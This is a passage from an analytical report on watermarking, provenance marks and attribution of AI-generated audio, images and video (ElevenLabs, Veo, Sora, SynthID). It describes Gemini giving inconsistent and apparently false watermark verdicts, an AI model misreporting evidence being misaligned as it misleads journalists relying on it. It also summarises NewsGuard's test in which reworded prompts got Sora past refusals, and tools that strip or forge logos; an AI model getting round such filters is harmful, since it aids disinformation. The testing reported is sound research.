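The provider has to log every generation, with the account, the time and enough of the content to recognise it later. It could keep the audio, a fingerprint computed from the audio, or the text the user typed. For the robocall, the text would probably have been the most useful, because a phone line distorts a voice but leaves the words intact, and few other customers are likely to have typed that script. Alternatively, the provider can hide an account number in a watermark and keep only a list of which number belongs to whom, but then the trace fails if the watermark does not survive.

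The provider also needs something that connects the account to a person, such as a credit card. Even then, it may identify the wrong person, as Microsoft found when people used stolen keys to make images through its customers' accounts.

How long the provider keeps the log also matters. Microsoft's usual limit of 30 days would have been enough for the robocall, since Pindrop published its analysis five days after Carpenter made the recording. Operation Undercut had been running since at least December 2023 when Recorded Future described it in November 2024, so a 30-day log would have lost records of most of the campaign.

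A longer log takes more privacy away, mostly from innocent people. ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, estimated in 2024 that 99% of uses were positive, and a log used to catch the other 1% has to cover everyone. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, warns ElevenLabs' customers that what they generate is not anonymous and that software and human reviewers monitor their activity. Police can ask for these records, and hackers can steal them.

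Logging typed text is most intrusive for some of the people the technology helps most. ElevenLabs recreates the voices of people who have lost their speech through illness or accident. If someone talks through the tool all day, a log of what they type is a transcript of their private conversations. The provider has good reason to keep a log, since without one Carpenter's account might have stayed open, but it should keep as little data as it can and delete that data on a fixed schedule.

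Account tracing also does less for a provider's reputation than one might expect, because it usually happens in private. The public learned from an anonymous source that ElevenLabs had found the robocall's maker, whereas anyone could read Pindrop's finding about the company.

### Marking and detection in 2026

In June 2026, ElevenLabs began adding Google's SynthID watermark to speech made by free users, and it planned to extend the watermark to all its customers and audio products during July. In the company's announcement, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher wrote that public detection was important to "keep us publicly accountable" if somebody got past its safeguards. Being named twice evidently hadn't led ElevenLabs to make its audio harder to trace, though Fletcher also mentioned that a growing number of jurisdictions require machine-readable marks.

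The new Audio Detector is free but requires an ElevenLabs account. It checks for the watermark first and uses the old classifier if it finds none. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector*, the documentation for the tool, gives the classifier's precision as 99% and its recall as 80% on unmodified files, meaning that 99% of its positive results are correct and it detects 80% of ElevenLabs clips.

The two methods leave gaps. No audio from before June 2026 has the watermark, and the classifier recognises only audio from ElevenLabs' older speech models. Both methods could therefore miss a clip made with a newer model in the spring of 2026. ElevenLabs also generally does not watermark output from other companies' models on its platform.

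It is unclear whether the new system would have caught the robocall. Fletcher lists compression, trimming and speed changes among the alterations the watermark survives, but does not mention phone calls, which also cut out the higher frequencies. ElevenLabs' other safeguards would now be a bigger obstacle to Carpenter, since its *Safety* page lists a block on cloning celebrities and other high-risk voices.

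People checking a suspicious clip also have to know which detector to use. According to ElevenLabs' documentation in late November 2026, no other platform could read its watermark. That would include the public detector Google opened in October, even though ElevenLabs uses Google's technology.

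## Visible logos on Veo and Sora videos

A specialist company took four days to identify the tool behind the Biden robocall. When racist videos spread on TikTok in the summer of 2025, anyone could see that many of them came from Veo, Google's video generator, because the word "Veo" was in the corner of the picture. The American watchdog group Media Matters brought the connection to Google into the news that July with *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views*.

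Many of the clips showed Black people as monkeys or criminals. In the most popular one, with 14.2 million views, a white police officer shouts that he has seen a Black person and fires his gun repeatedly. Others mocked Asian and Jewish people. One, with a million views, showed a Nazi concentration camp in the style of a cheerful video diary. Google had released this version of the generator, Veo 3, only on 20 May.

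Media Matters looked at other signs besides the logo. Every clip was at most eight seconds long, Veo 3's limit, or consisted of pieces that short. Some accounts mentioned Veo or AI in their names, captions or hashtags. Media Matters accepted any of several signs, so some of the clips may have had no logo. It wrote only that the videos were "seemingly" made with Veo. That caution was sensible, since a logo is easy to forge, but there was little apparent reason to forge one here, and the attribution was very probably right for most of the clips. Roth, reporting for The Verge, also wrote that the videos appeared to come from Google's tool. The Israeli technology site CTech said without qualification that Veo 3 had created them.

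Google's name was in these stories partly because it had kept a promise. During the Biden administration, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Google, OpenAI and other companies committed to developing systems to let users know when AI had generated something. Anyone who noticed the logo learned that AI had generated the video and whose tool to blame.

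Whether Google deserved the blame depends on its filters, and some clips were much easier to catch than others. One video showed monkeys running wild in a restaurant and throwing watermelon. A request for that scene could look like harmless slapstick, and much of the racism came from the title, "Average Waffle House in Atlanta". Google's failure to block the police shooting video is harder to excuse, because the officer's line about a Black victim is in the generated speech.

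TikTok's responsibility was clearer than Google's, because TikTok already banned videos that dehumanise racial groups, yet these were spreading apparently unchecked. Mashable (2025) contacted both companies, so Google faced questions about videos that it had not posted and that TikTok was distributing.

Google owns both Veo and YouTube, so it had no other company to share the blame with over the YouTube channel Woman Shot A.I. The channel opened on 20 June 2025 and posted 27 videos of women being shot in the head, which drew more than 175,000 views. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* reported that the videos carried a Veo watermark in the bottom right corner, and that YouTube removed the channel after the reporters asked about it. Google's filters should have refused the requests unless the channel's owner had found a clever way to disguise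 them. In this case the logo probably exposed a real failure, and Google would look bad under both fault-based and output-based blame.

### Sora 2's safeguards at launch

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own app for sharing clips, on 30 September 2025. OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that all outputs carried a visible watermark "at launch" and that all Sora videos included Content Credentials. It also had internal search tools that could match a video's images or sound to Sora's output.

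The filters checked the written request, frames from the finished video and a transcript of its sound. Sora was supposed to block videos of public figures, except those who had agreed to share their likeness through a feature of the app. OpenAI also scanned everything in the app's feed, but that could not stop people from downloading clips and posting them elsewhere.

These safeguards were fairly strict for the time. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo deepfaked himself* described Sora as "highly restricted", while xAI's Grok was at the permissive end. But the detection company Reality Defender got past Sora's identity checks within 24 hours of the launch, according to Weatherbed's *Sora is showing us how broken deepfake detection is*.

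In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, tested Sora's filters by requesting videos of 20 false claims that had recently spread online. When Sora refused, they reworded the request up to twice. Sora produced videos for 16 of the claims, including all five that came from Russian influence operations. It produced 11 of the 16 on the first attempt. One video showed an election official in Moldova destroying pro-Russian ballots, and another showed immigration officers detaining a toddler.

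That 80% success rate needs some care. NewsGuard left out six recent claims about named public officials, because OpenAI's policy was to refuse such requests. If Sora had refused all six, the rate would have been:

16 ÷ 26 = 62%

It is also hard for a filter to recognise a false claim when the scene is ordinary. One of the videos showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would not sponsor the Super Bowl, a scene that could also appear in a comedy sketch. The reworded prompts are stronger evidence against the safeguards, since they produced five videos that Sora had at first refused to make. OpenAI seems to have fixed at least one gap quickly. On 10 October the phrase "Ukraine's wartime chief" produced a man resembling President Volodymyr Zelensky, but the same trick failed on several accounts five days later.

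### Removing the logo

In OpenAI's first version of Sora, released in December 2024, the logo stayed in the bottom right corner, where anyone could crop it out. In Sora 2 it moved around the frame, which made cropping harder. Axios reported that tutorials on removing it appeared on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week of the launch.

Rubinson and Chomnalez uploaded a Sora video to a free tool from BasedLabs AI, which erased the logo in about four minutes and left slight blurring where it had been. 404 Media tested three removal sites for *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web*, and each produced a clean copy in seconds. NewsGuard asked OpenAI about the ease of removal, but a spokesperson responded by listing the company's marks and safeguards.

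The logo also helps chatbots recognise AI-generated videos, which gives deceivers another reason to remove it. NewsGuard later showed 20 Sora videos to three chatbots and asked whether they were real or AI-generated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reports that after analysts removed the logo, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated in 95% of tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Google's Gemini in 78%. With the logo in place, the rates were 30%, 7.5% and zero. NewsGuard also found that the logo seemed to prompt the chatbots to search more thoroughly for fact-checks.

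Most people who remove the logo probably don't intend to deceive anyone about politics. Advertisers want a clean picture, and Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that accounts posting low-quality AI clips want to earn money from the platforms before the platforms learn to limit them. Propagandists use the same free tools. The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, described a Russian video about a Ukrainian corruption scandal. The video's maker had obscured the Sora watermarks so crudely that analysts could still identify OpenAI as the source.

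A missing logo did not always protect the person who made the video. A clip reposted 16,000 times on X appears to show a British soldier berating a policeman for arresting people over "words". Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert, told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that the clip's 15-second length suggested it was made with Sora 2, and that somebody might have cropped it to hide the watermarks. Full Fact contacted OpenAI, which investigated and banned the user who created the clip. OpenAI did not say how it found the account, but its internal search tools could have matched the clip even without a logo.

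Only OpenAI could run such a search, because it kept those tools internal. Until OpenAI banned the creator, Full Fact had only an expert's opinion that the clip was probably from Sora.

### From "all outputs" to "many outputs"

OpenAI also sold a way to avoid the logo. *Sora is here*, its announcement of the first version, described visible watermarks as the default. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) reported that subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan could switch them off. People on the $20 Plus plan had to keep the logo or crop it out.

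OpenAI promised a logo on all Sora 2 outputs only at launch, and that promise lasted about eleven days. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) reported that around 11 October the logo disappeared from videos that Pro subscribers made from written descriptions, including ones they had made earlier. Videos based on an uploaded image kept it, as did everything made on the Plus plan. Kapwing's *How to Download Sora Videos*, a guide from a company that sells video-editing software, adds that a logo-free video must show no real person except the user. Developers who used Sora through OpenAI's API got videos without a logo on any plan.

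By the following spring OpenAI had changed its wording, writing in *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) that "many outputs" had visible, moving watermarks. The same paragraph still began by saying that every Sora video included both visible and invisible signals of its origin, which is hard to reconcile with "many".

The exemption for Pro subscribers sensibly left the logo on videos that used somebody else's face, which were the most likely to hurt a particular person. But a fake news report read by an invented presenter is made from text and shows no real person, so it would have qualified for a download without the logo. Most of the videos that NewsGuard got from Sora were of this kind. A propagandist who paid $200 for Pro did not need a tool to remove the logo from such videos.

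OpenAI had commercial reasons for offering the exemption. A customer on a business plan complained on OpenAI's forum, in a thread called *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, that the moving logo made videos "totally unusable" and offered to verify their identity in return for videos without it. That is a reasonable request from someone making an advertisement. The logo also advertised Sora whenever a clip spread, so OpenAI benefited both from leaving it on free videos and from charging to remove it.

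The exemption also affected whether viewers could identify a video's creator. The visible watermarks that OpenAI described in March included the creator's name, so the public could learn who had made a marked clip as well as which company's tool they had used. That is more than Microsoft's Content Credentials offered. But a viewer who saw a Pro subscriber's copy without the logo could identify neither the subscriber nor OpenAI, although OpenAI could still identify the subscriber from its own records.

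### Where the metadata went

A clean video was supposed to have Content Credentials so that a journalist could still check its origin. One user who examined downloaded files reported on a forum that OpenAI had not kept this promise. According to the post, only the clean copies for Pro subscribers had Content Credentials, and videos with the logo had none.

Tests by journalists suggest that whether a Sora video kept its provenance record depended on how people saved the file. The Washington Post made a video with Sora and found a record that included the words "Issued by OpenAI". In January 2026, The Decoder's reporter found that Sora's download button kept the record, but right-clicking on the video and choosing "Save as" did not. That could explain the forum user's result, although OpenAI may also have changed its software between the tests. The user was right that some Sora files lacked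 the record but, if the Post's clip had a logo, wrong that videos with a logo never had it.

The Post also found that the version of Sora for developers added neither a logo nor Content Credentials. OpenAI's claim about "all Sora videos" could therefore be true only of videos made on its own app and website.

Whether a video had the record to begin with made little difference on social media. The Post uploaded its clip to eight large platforms, and all of them removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything, by putting the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which people see only if they click through. Several of the companies that failed the test belong to the coalition behind Content Credentials, and Google, Meta and Microsoft help run it.

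Larger audits found a similar pattern. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in autumn 2025. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Its follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 new images and videos in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

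Some of the failures were compatibility problems. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, from a standards body for the news industry, noted that Pinterest picked up OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both companies used the same standard. Meta recorded the origin of its AI images in another format, which Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Platforms also have reasons not to try very hard. Alon Yamin, whose company Copyleaks sells detection software, told The New York Times that platforms had no financial incentive to limit AI videos as long as people kept clicking on them. That is probably true, but he has a commercial interest in the issue. Weatherbed described a more sympathetic reason for caution. Meta changed its "Made by AI" tag to "AI Info" after photographers complained that it mislabelled real photographs they had edited in Photoshop. Andy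 Parsons of Adobe, who helped to develop the standard, said that some platforms read the metadata for their own purposes and show nothing to users. A platform may therefore know that a video came from Sora without telling viewers.

Content Credentials are the hardest of Sora's marks to forge, but a platform that discards them also discards OpenAI's signed name. The logo stays in the video, so the public on social media identified OpenAI mainly by its least reliable mark, which anyone can remove or imitate.

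### Viewers who missed the logo

People often believed the videos even when the logo was visible. Futurism described a Sora clip in which a protester harasses a US National Guardsman and gets pepper-sprayed. The clip got more than 40 million views on Instagram, and most commenters appeared not to notice the watermark. NewsGuard identified three Sora videos that went viral with the logo in place, all passed off as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The clip Futurism described may be one of them.

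In India, a TikTok video seemed to show a man cooking biryani with gutter water. The New York Times reported that the video had the Sora watermark and that its creator said it was AI-generated. Accounts on X and Facebook still shared it as real, in posts that stoked hostility to Muslims. The watermark and the creator's statement both disclosed that AI had made the video, and the harm came from people who passed it on.

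Professionals missed the logo too. The German broadcaster ZDF aired a clip of children clinging to their mother as American immigration agents arrested her. Euronews (2026) reported that the clip had a Sora watermark. ZDF apologised and recalled a correspondent. In NewsGuard's test, Grok mistook the logo on a fake report about fighter jets for the name of a news organisation, "Sora News".

The logo was more useful to fact-checkers. Duke (2025), in *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real*, examined clips of New York police confronting immigration agents. Many of the original versions had the Sora label, which identified the tool. Duke used the earliest posts to trace many of the clips to one creator, who had posted them on TikTok and Instagram before others copied them.

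OpenAI received a lot of blame during these months. The Decoder's *The long-predicted deepfake dystopia has arrived with Sora 2* acknowledged that Google and Chinese companies had similar generators, but argued that Sora's reach, with over a million downloads in five days, "puts the bulk of the responsibility on OpenAI". This is close to output-based blame because it depends on how many people used the tool. Weatherbed's criticism was mostly about fault. She called OpenAI's role in the coalition behind Content Credentials hypocritical, because its protections against the abuse of real people's likenesses were "half-baked" and its watermarks were easy to remove.

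OpenAI replied to The New York Times that Sora was one of dozens of similar tools, many with no safeguards. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, partly supported that defence. He told 404 Media that OpenAI was decent at using watermarks, Content Credentials and filters, but that somebody else would soon release a model without them. He also asked whether OpenAI would ban users who got around its filters, and the Full Fact case shows it did so at least once.

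I doubt the logo was the main reason for the criticism. The app was famous, and reporters could make alarming videos with it themselves, so OpenAI would have attracted attention even without a watermark. But the logo let fact-checkers and journalists name OpenAI as the source of particular viral clips, which they could rarely do for a tool that didn't mark its videos.

### Putting a Sora logo on real footage

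As tools for removing logos multiplied, programmers also made tools to add them. Mediabunny's *Sora Watermarker* is a web page that adds the Sora logo to any video a visitor selects. Its developer presented it as a joke and a technical demonstration, in response to an earlier site, SoraMarker. The page processes the video on the visitor's device, so there is no upload to trace.

The joke has an obvious malicious use. Suppose a bystander films a policeman beating a man. The policeman's supporters could add a Sora logo to a copy and circulate it as evidence that the beating never happened. Roboin Blog warned in October 2025 that people could use such tools to pass off genuine videos as fakes, but gave no example of anyone doing so. The danger is plausible, but there is much less evidence of it than of people removing logos.

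People have discredited real pictures with other kinds of invented proof. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) documents two examples. After a strike on Tehran on 1 March 2026, a user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed that a photojournalist's pictures of the victims were AI-generated. Experts who examined the heatmaps thought they were fabricated, and a second photographer had recorded the same scene from another position. Days later, an account with a scientific-sounding name used meaningless image analysis to attack a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran, in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views.

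A fake logo would be easier to make and understand than a heatmap. But unlike someone who posts a heatmap, the forger has to alter the video, so anyone who finds an earlier copy without the logo can expose the forgery. Tools that remove logos weaken this defence, because the forger can claim that someone removed the logo from that copy.

Content Credentials from a camera could settle an argument over whether a video's Sora logo is false, if the camera recorded them and the platform kept them. Missing OpenAI credentials would not settle it, because platforms also remove them from videos that Sora did generate. OpenAI could search its records for a match, and finding none would be fairly good evidence that the logo was false. But outsiders would have to take the company's word for the result, and OpenAI would have an interest in the answer.

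A forged Sora logo on real footage would mainly harm the people in it, because viewers would discount the footage as evidence. It would harm OpenAI less, by leading the public to attribute to Sora a video it never made. Better filters would not help, because the forger never uses Sora. Forgers can also imitate hidden watermarks, though with more effort.

### The closure of Sora

Sora closed on 26 April 2026. OpenAI added a one-line notice to its safety pages saying the product was no longer available, and gave no reason there. AARP's *Why AI slop is dangerous*, written after the closure, treated the abuses of Sora as a warning about other video generators. It recalled that OpenAI, at the request of Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, had stopped users from making videos of him, but that dispute was about his likeness and did not involve the logo.

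There is no good evidence that provenance marks contributed to Sora's closure. OpenAI had updated its safety page only 34 days earlier to describe a new feature for making videos from photographs of family and friends. These videos always kept their watermarks when users shared them. If OpenAI had been closing Sora because its marks brought too much blame, it would have had little reason to extend them to a new feature.

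The closure makes one kind of forgery easier to recognise. If footage of an event after 26 April 2026 carries a Sora logo, it can't be an ordinary output of the app. Someone has either given an older clip a false date or added the logo.

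## Google's SynthID detector and its correct and wrong attributions

Unlike the visible logo on a Sora video, an invisible watermark can be read only with a detector. On 7 October 2026, Google opened its SynthID detector to everyone as a free website. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to check whether a file came from Google's AI or from its industry partners' tools. Users rely on the detector to identify the company, so an error can attribute a picture to a company whose tools never touched it and make a genuine photograph look fake.

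### What the detector reports

A visitor to Google's SynthID detector signs in, uploads an image, video or sound file, and gets one of two results. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the site's FAQ on what they mean. "Watermark detected" means that the signal is present and that an AI model using SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the software did not confidently find a signal, which does not rule out AI. According to the FAQ, the detector can in very rare cases react to a file that nobody watermarked, and people should collect more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

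A positive answer can also name a company. Google's sample result for a video reads "was made or edited with Google AI". Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*, points out that this leaves open whether AI made the whole file or only altered part of it. For video and audio, the detector flags the segments that contain the watermark, which gives some idea of how much of the file came from AI. For a still image, it reports only whether there is a watermark. Google had promised more in its May 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, which said the first version, for journalists and researchers, would highlight the parts of a file most likely to have the watermark.

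The site covers media from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google says Apple will follow "soon". The site does not cover ElevenLabs, although Massin (2026) listed it as a Google partner in July in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*. OpenAI joined on 19 May 2026. It announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would add SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and it extended the watermark to audio on 31 July.

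Until October, people had to guess which company's checker to try. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) explains that Google's chatbot, Gemini, recognised only marks from Google's tools, and OpenAI's website recognised only marks from OpenAI's. Meta has a separate checker for pictures from its own image models. Constantin notes that Reuters tested it in July and found that it missed fakes made with Meta's models after they were cropped.

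People use SynthID checks heavily, though they check only a tiny share of the files that have the watermark. Google reports more than a million requests a day through its search engine, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser. In May it had counted 50 million checks in total through the Gemini app, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Over the same period, the number of marked images and videos rose from more than 100 billion on 19 May to more than 180 billion on 7 October:

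80 billion ÷ 141 days ≈ 570 million a day

Google's totals are rounded minimums, so this is a rough figure, but it implies several hundred newly marked files for every check.

Visitors to the detector's website need a Google, OpenAI or Apple account, and a Google representative told Simons that there was no other way to get access. The site has a daily usage limit, and its terms ban automated bulk checking. Google deletes each upload but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. These rules hinder forgers, but also independent researchers who want to measure how often the detector is wrong.

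### The McConnell hospital photograph

Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky went into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June 2026, and the public saw little of him in the following weeks. On 7 July an account on X posted a picture of him in a hospital bed, covered in tubes and apparently on life support. The image spread on X and Reddit. The next day the fact-checking site Snopes reported that it had found a SynthID watermark in the image and that AI had generated it.

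The technology press credited Google. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026) called the episode the watermark's first major win, and eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) said SynthID had worked exactly as Google said it would. Neither article named the company whose tool had made the picture, and both mentioned OpenAI only as a participant in the SynthID programme and the owner of a checking website.

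The tool was almost certainly OpenAI's. Payne (2026), in *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, reported for the fact-checking site Lead Stories that OpenAI's checker had found a SynthID watermark in what appears to be the same picture. That checker recognises only OpenAI's version of the watermark, so it should not have detected one in a picture from Gemini. Payne also found flaws, such as tubes that blended together without connecting to anything, which suggest that AI made the picture but not which company's AI.

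The watermark therefore identified the right company to anyone who used the right checker, but Google got most of the attention, and it was favorable. I found nobody who blamed Google for making the image. These articles didn't criticize OpenAI either, or discuss why its filters had let somebody make a picture of a living senator on life support, although Google had faced that kind of question over Veo a year earlier.

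The marks themselves probably explain part of the difference. The visible word "Veo" in the corner of a racist video is the name of the product that made it. SynthID is the name of a detection technology, and most readers come across it in stories about how a fake was caught. OpenAI had adopted a watermark known by Google's brand, so Google got the headlines and OpenAI, which supplied the picture, got very little notice. A single hoax about one politician was also a smaller scandal than a stream of racist videos with millions of views.

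The confusion over who had made the picture also led both articles to give poor advice, suggesting that readers could check an image by asking Gemini. Google warns on its help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, that Gemini can recognise only content from Google's own tools. When the eWeek writer ran a small test, Gemini missed a picture from ChatGPT. A reader who asked Gemini about the McConnell picture, the fake that had just made SynthID famous, would probably have got a negative answer.

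In the same test, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The Next Web had explained the McConnell result by saying that the watermark survives screenshots. The failure suggests that it may not always do so, though one failure in a small test does not disprove the claim.

OpenAI's adoption of SynthID still made a difference. The hoax spread seven weeks after OpenAI started using the watermark. Before then, OpenAI's images had only Content Credentials, which a screenshot removes. Without SynthID, fact-checkers would have had to rely on the badly drawn tubes as evidence, and probably could not have shown whose tool was used.

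The watermark was less useful to Senator McConnell when people doubted a genuine photograph, because the absence of a SynthID watermark could not show that the picture was real. Some days after the hoax, PolitiFact investigated suspicions that a photograph from McConnell's office was AI-generated. Experts found no sign of AI, and one of them thought the version on McConnell's website was oddly framed because it had simply been cropped.

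### Fact-checkers' everyday use

Fact-checkers now routinely use SynthID. Snopes told its newsletter readers that SynthID appears in practically all of its stories debunking fake images because it is convenient, but advised against using it as the only evidence. Full Fact, the British charity that helped to get a Sora user banned, could often use such a tool. It reported in *What’s the harm?* (2026) that false AI-generated content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked.

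In a typical case, people on social media claimed that a picture of a huge crowd showed the Unite the Kingdom march in London on 16 May 2026. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reported that the picture had Google's watermark. The picture had also been online since at least February, which alone disproved the claim. The article mentions Google only as part of the evidence.

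Full Fact examined four fake videos of Muslims praying in the middle of busy British roads lined with Union flags. The videos drew hundreds of negative comments from people who apparently believed them. All four had SynthID in both the pictures and the sound. A mark in both is much stronger evidence of a fake than a mark in only one, since a genuine video with an AI-generated soundtrack would have it only in the sound. Full Fact still cautioned that the watermark could not establish how AI had been used.

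Fact-checks have linked images to OpenAI in the same way. In September, Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced a fake photograph of Britain's home secretary to OpenAI's tools. In November, *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) did the same for a viral image of a badly damaged skyscraper in Saudi Arabia. Full Fact also compared the Saudi image with official pictures of recent attacks and found that they did not match.

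People who make fakes occasionally confirm an attribution. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, fact-checkers found Google's watermark in fake pictures of his arrest. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, the creator of one viral picture told the news agency AFP that he had made it with Gemini and cropped out a watermark, presumably the visible logo, before posting it.

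### Why counts of marked fakes mislead

Counting the fakes that verdicts like these attribute to each company's tools would not show which company has the worst safeguards, even if every attribution were correct. Google would probably rank near the top of such a count, and readers might take that as evidence that its safeguards were among the worst.

As with the narration in Operation Undercut, fact-checkers can usually name a company only when its tool leaves a recognisable trace, so fakes from tools that leave none are rarely counted against any company. Nobody can even prove that some of those fakes are fake. Time pressure may skew the totals further toward companies whose tools leave traces, because a busy newsroom has a reason to choose a picture it can debunk in a minute over one that needs a day of expert analysis.

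The number of harmful images a tool produces also depends on how much people use it. Gemini has more than a billion monthly users and makes over 150 million images a day, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). A tool used on that scale would produce many harmful images even if its filters stopped nearly every bad request, possibly more than a small generator with no filters.

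The date on which a company starts marking also affects its total. Both of the Full Fact verdicts that named OpenAI came after it adopted SynthID in May 2026. A monthly chart of OpenAI's traced fakes might show a jump that summer because people could now recognise its pictures, even if its filters had not got worse. Google's total could also rise as it marks more files. It had marked more than 20 billion pieces of content when it announced image checks in its chatbot in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, and more than 180 billion images and videos by October 2026. If the harmful share had stayed the same, there would have been about nine times as many harmful files to find.

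A better way to compare safeguards is to send the same requests to each company's tool and record what gets through, as the Tow Center did with pictures of well-known people at protests. That method does not depend on marks, so a company cannot improve its score by dropping them. Counts of marked fakes still have other uses, such as learning what kinds of fakes people make with a particular tool.

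### The White House's altered photograph

The attributions described so far were right or very probably right. The most embarrassing doubtful one involved an image that the White House posted on X in January 2026, showing the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong sobbing as officers arrested her. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed.

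The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes its reporters' attempt to learn whether someone had used Google's AI to add the tears. They followed Google's instructions and uploaded three files to Gemini: the White House picture, a cropped and re-saved copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini responded that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the White House picture and its copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept then published a story saying that the White House had posted an image doctored with Google's AI.

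A few hours later, Google said it could not reproduce the result and asked for the files. When the reporters tried again, Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID and called the White House picture authentic. It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, although the question was about the picture of her in tears. On another attempt less than an hour later, Gemini's answer was that SynthID had found the image was *not* made with Google AI.

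The Intercept could not tell whether Gemini had detected a watermark that was not there in its first answer or missed a real one in its later answers, because the public detector did not exist yet. A detector runs a fixed calculation and should give the same file the same score every time, so answers that change within a few hours are more likely to come from the chatbot that passes on the result. Google had explained that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to write a reply. By comparing the three files, a language model could have worked out which ones had been altered without finding any watermark, because the difference was obvious.

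That explanation is only plausible, and Google never gave its own. Its staff could not reproduce the first answer, which is some evidence that the answer was wrong, though Google had an interest in that conclusion. The reporters had not saved the exact wording of their question, which made the error harder to trace. They gave Google the files and details of their question so that it could search its records, but Google spokesperson Katelin Jabbari eventually replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

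If the first answer was wrong, Google's own chatbot falsely linked Google to government propaganda. In that case, stricter filters on Google's image generator would not have helped, because the generator may have had no part in the picture. The evidence that somebody had altered the photograph did not depend on Google. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest, said she was not crying, and the White House responded to questions with "The memes will continue."

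### Mixed-up answers in Gemini

In July 2026 Lead Stories found a fault in Gemini that anyone could reproduce. Schenk (2026), in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, first noticed that Gemini had reported a watermark in a video in one chat but none in the same video in later chats.

To find the cause, Schenk used Gemini to make a picture of a robot and took a real photograph of a fact-checker. He also made a short video of each. In each of four separate chats, he uploaded a file and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded a file of the opposite kind, such as the AI picture after the real photograph, and asked again.

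In all four chats, Gemini repeated its first answer for the second file, so four of the eight answers were wrong. It reported a watermark in two genuine files and missed the watermark in two AI-generated ones. Other staff members reproduced the fault with different files, even when the first was a picture and the next was a video. Each time, Gemini briefly displayed a notice that it was contacting the detection tool, so the user had no reason to suspect a problem.

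Schenk suspected the fault came from building the detector into a chatbot, because Gemini could confuse one result with another before reporting it. He advised people to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and Lead Stories' tests seemed to confirm this.

The fault does not easily explain the White House case. It would have given all three of The Intercept's files the same result, but Gemini gave the crying pictures a different result from Noem's version. The two episodes probably had different causes, but the chatbot is the likely source of the error in both. Chatbots also make mistakes about images without consulting a detector. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors by AI chatbots in a five-month trial. Most of the chatbots called one AI-generated image real. It supposedly showed the cabin window through which a passenger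 had nearly been sucked out on a Ryanair flight.

### Five politicians' pictures

The public website does not use the chatbot, but it produced disputed results within two weeks of opening. On 21 October, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five apparently real images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the people who had posted them denied. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

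The detector may have reported a watermark where there was none, or somebody may have added one by editing a real photograph with a Google tool. An aide who removed a stranger from the background might not think of that as using AI, and the politician might not know about the edit. In that case the label would be literally true but misleading, much as in the scenario Young and colleagues described.

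Random error alone is an unlikely explanation. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images, it would have to check about 5,000 of them to produce five mistakes:

5 ÷ 0.001 = 5,000

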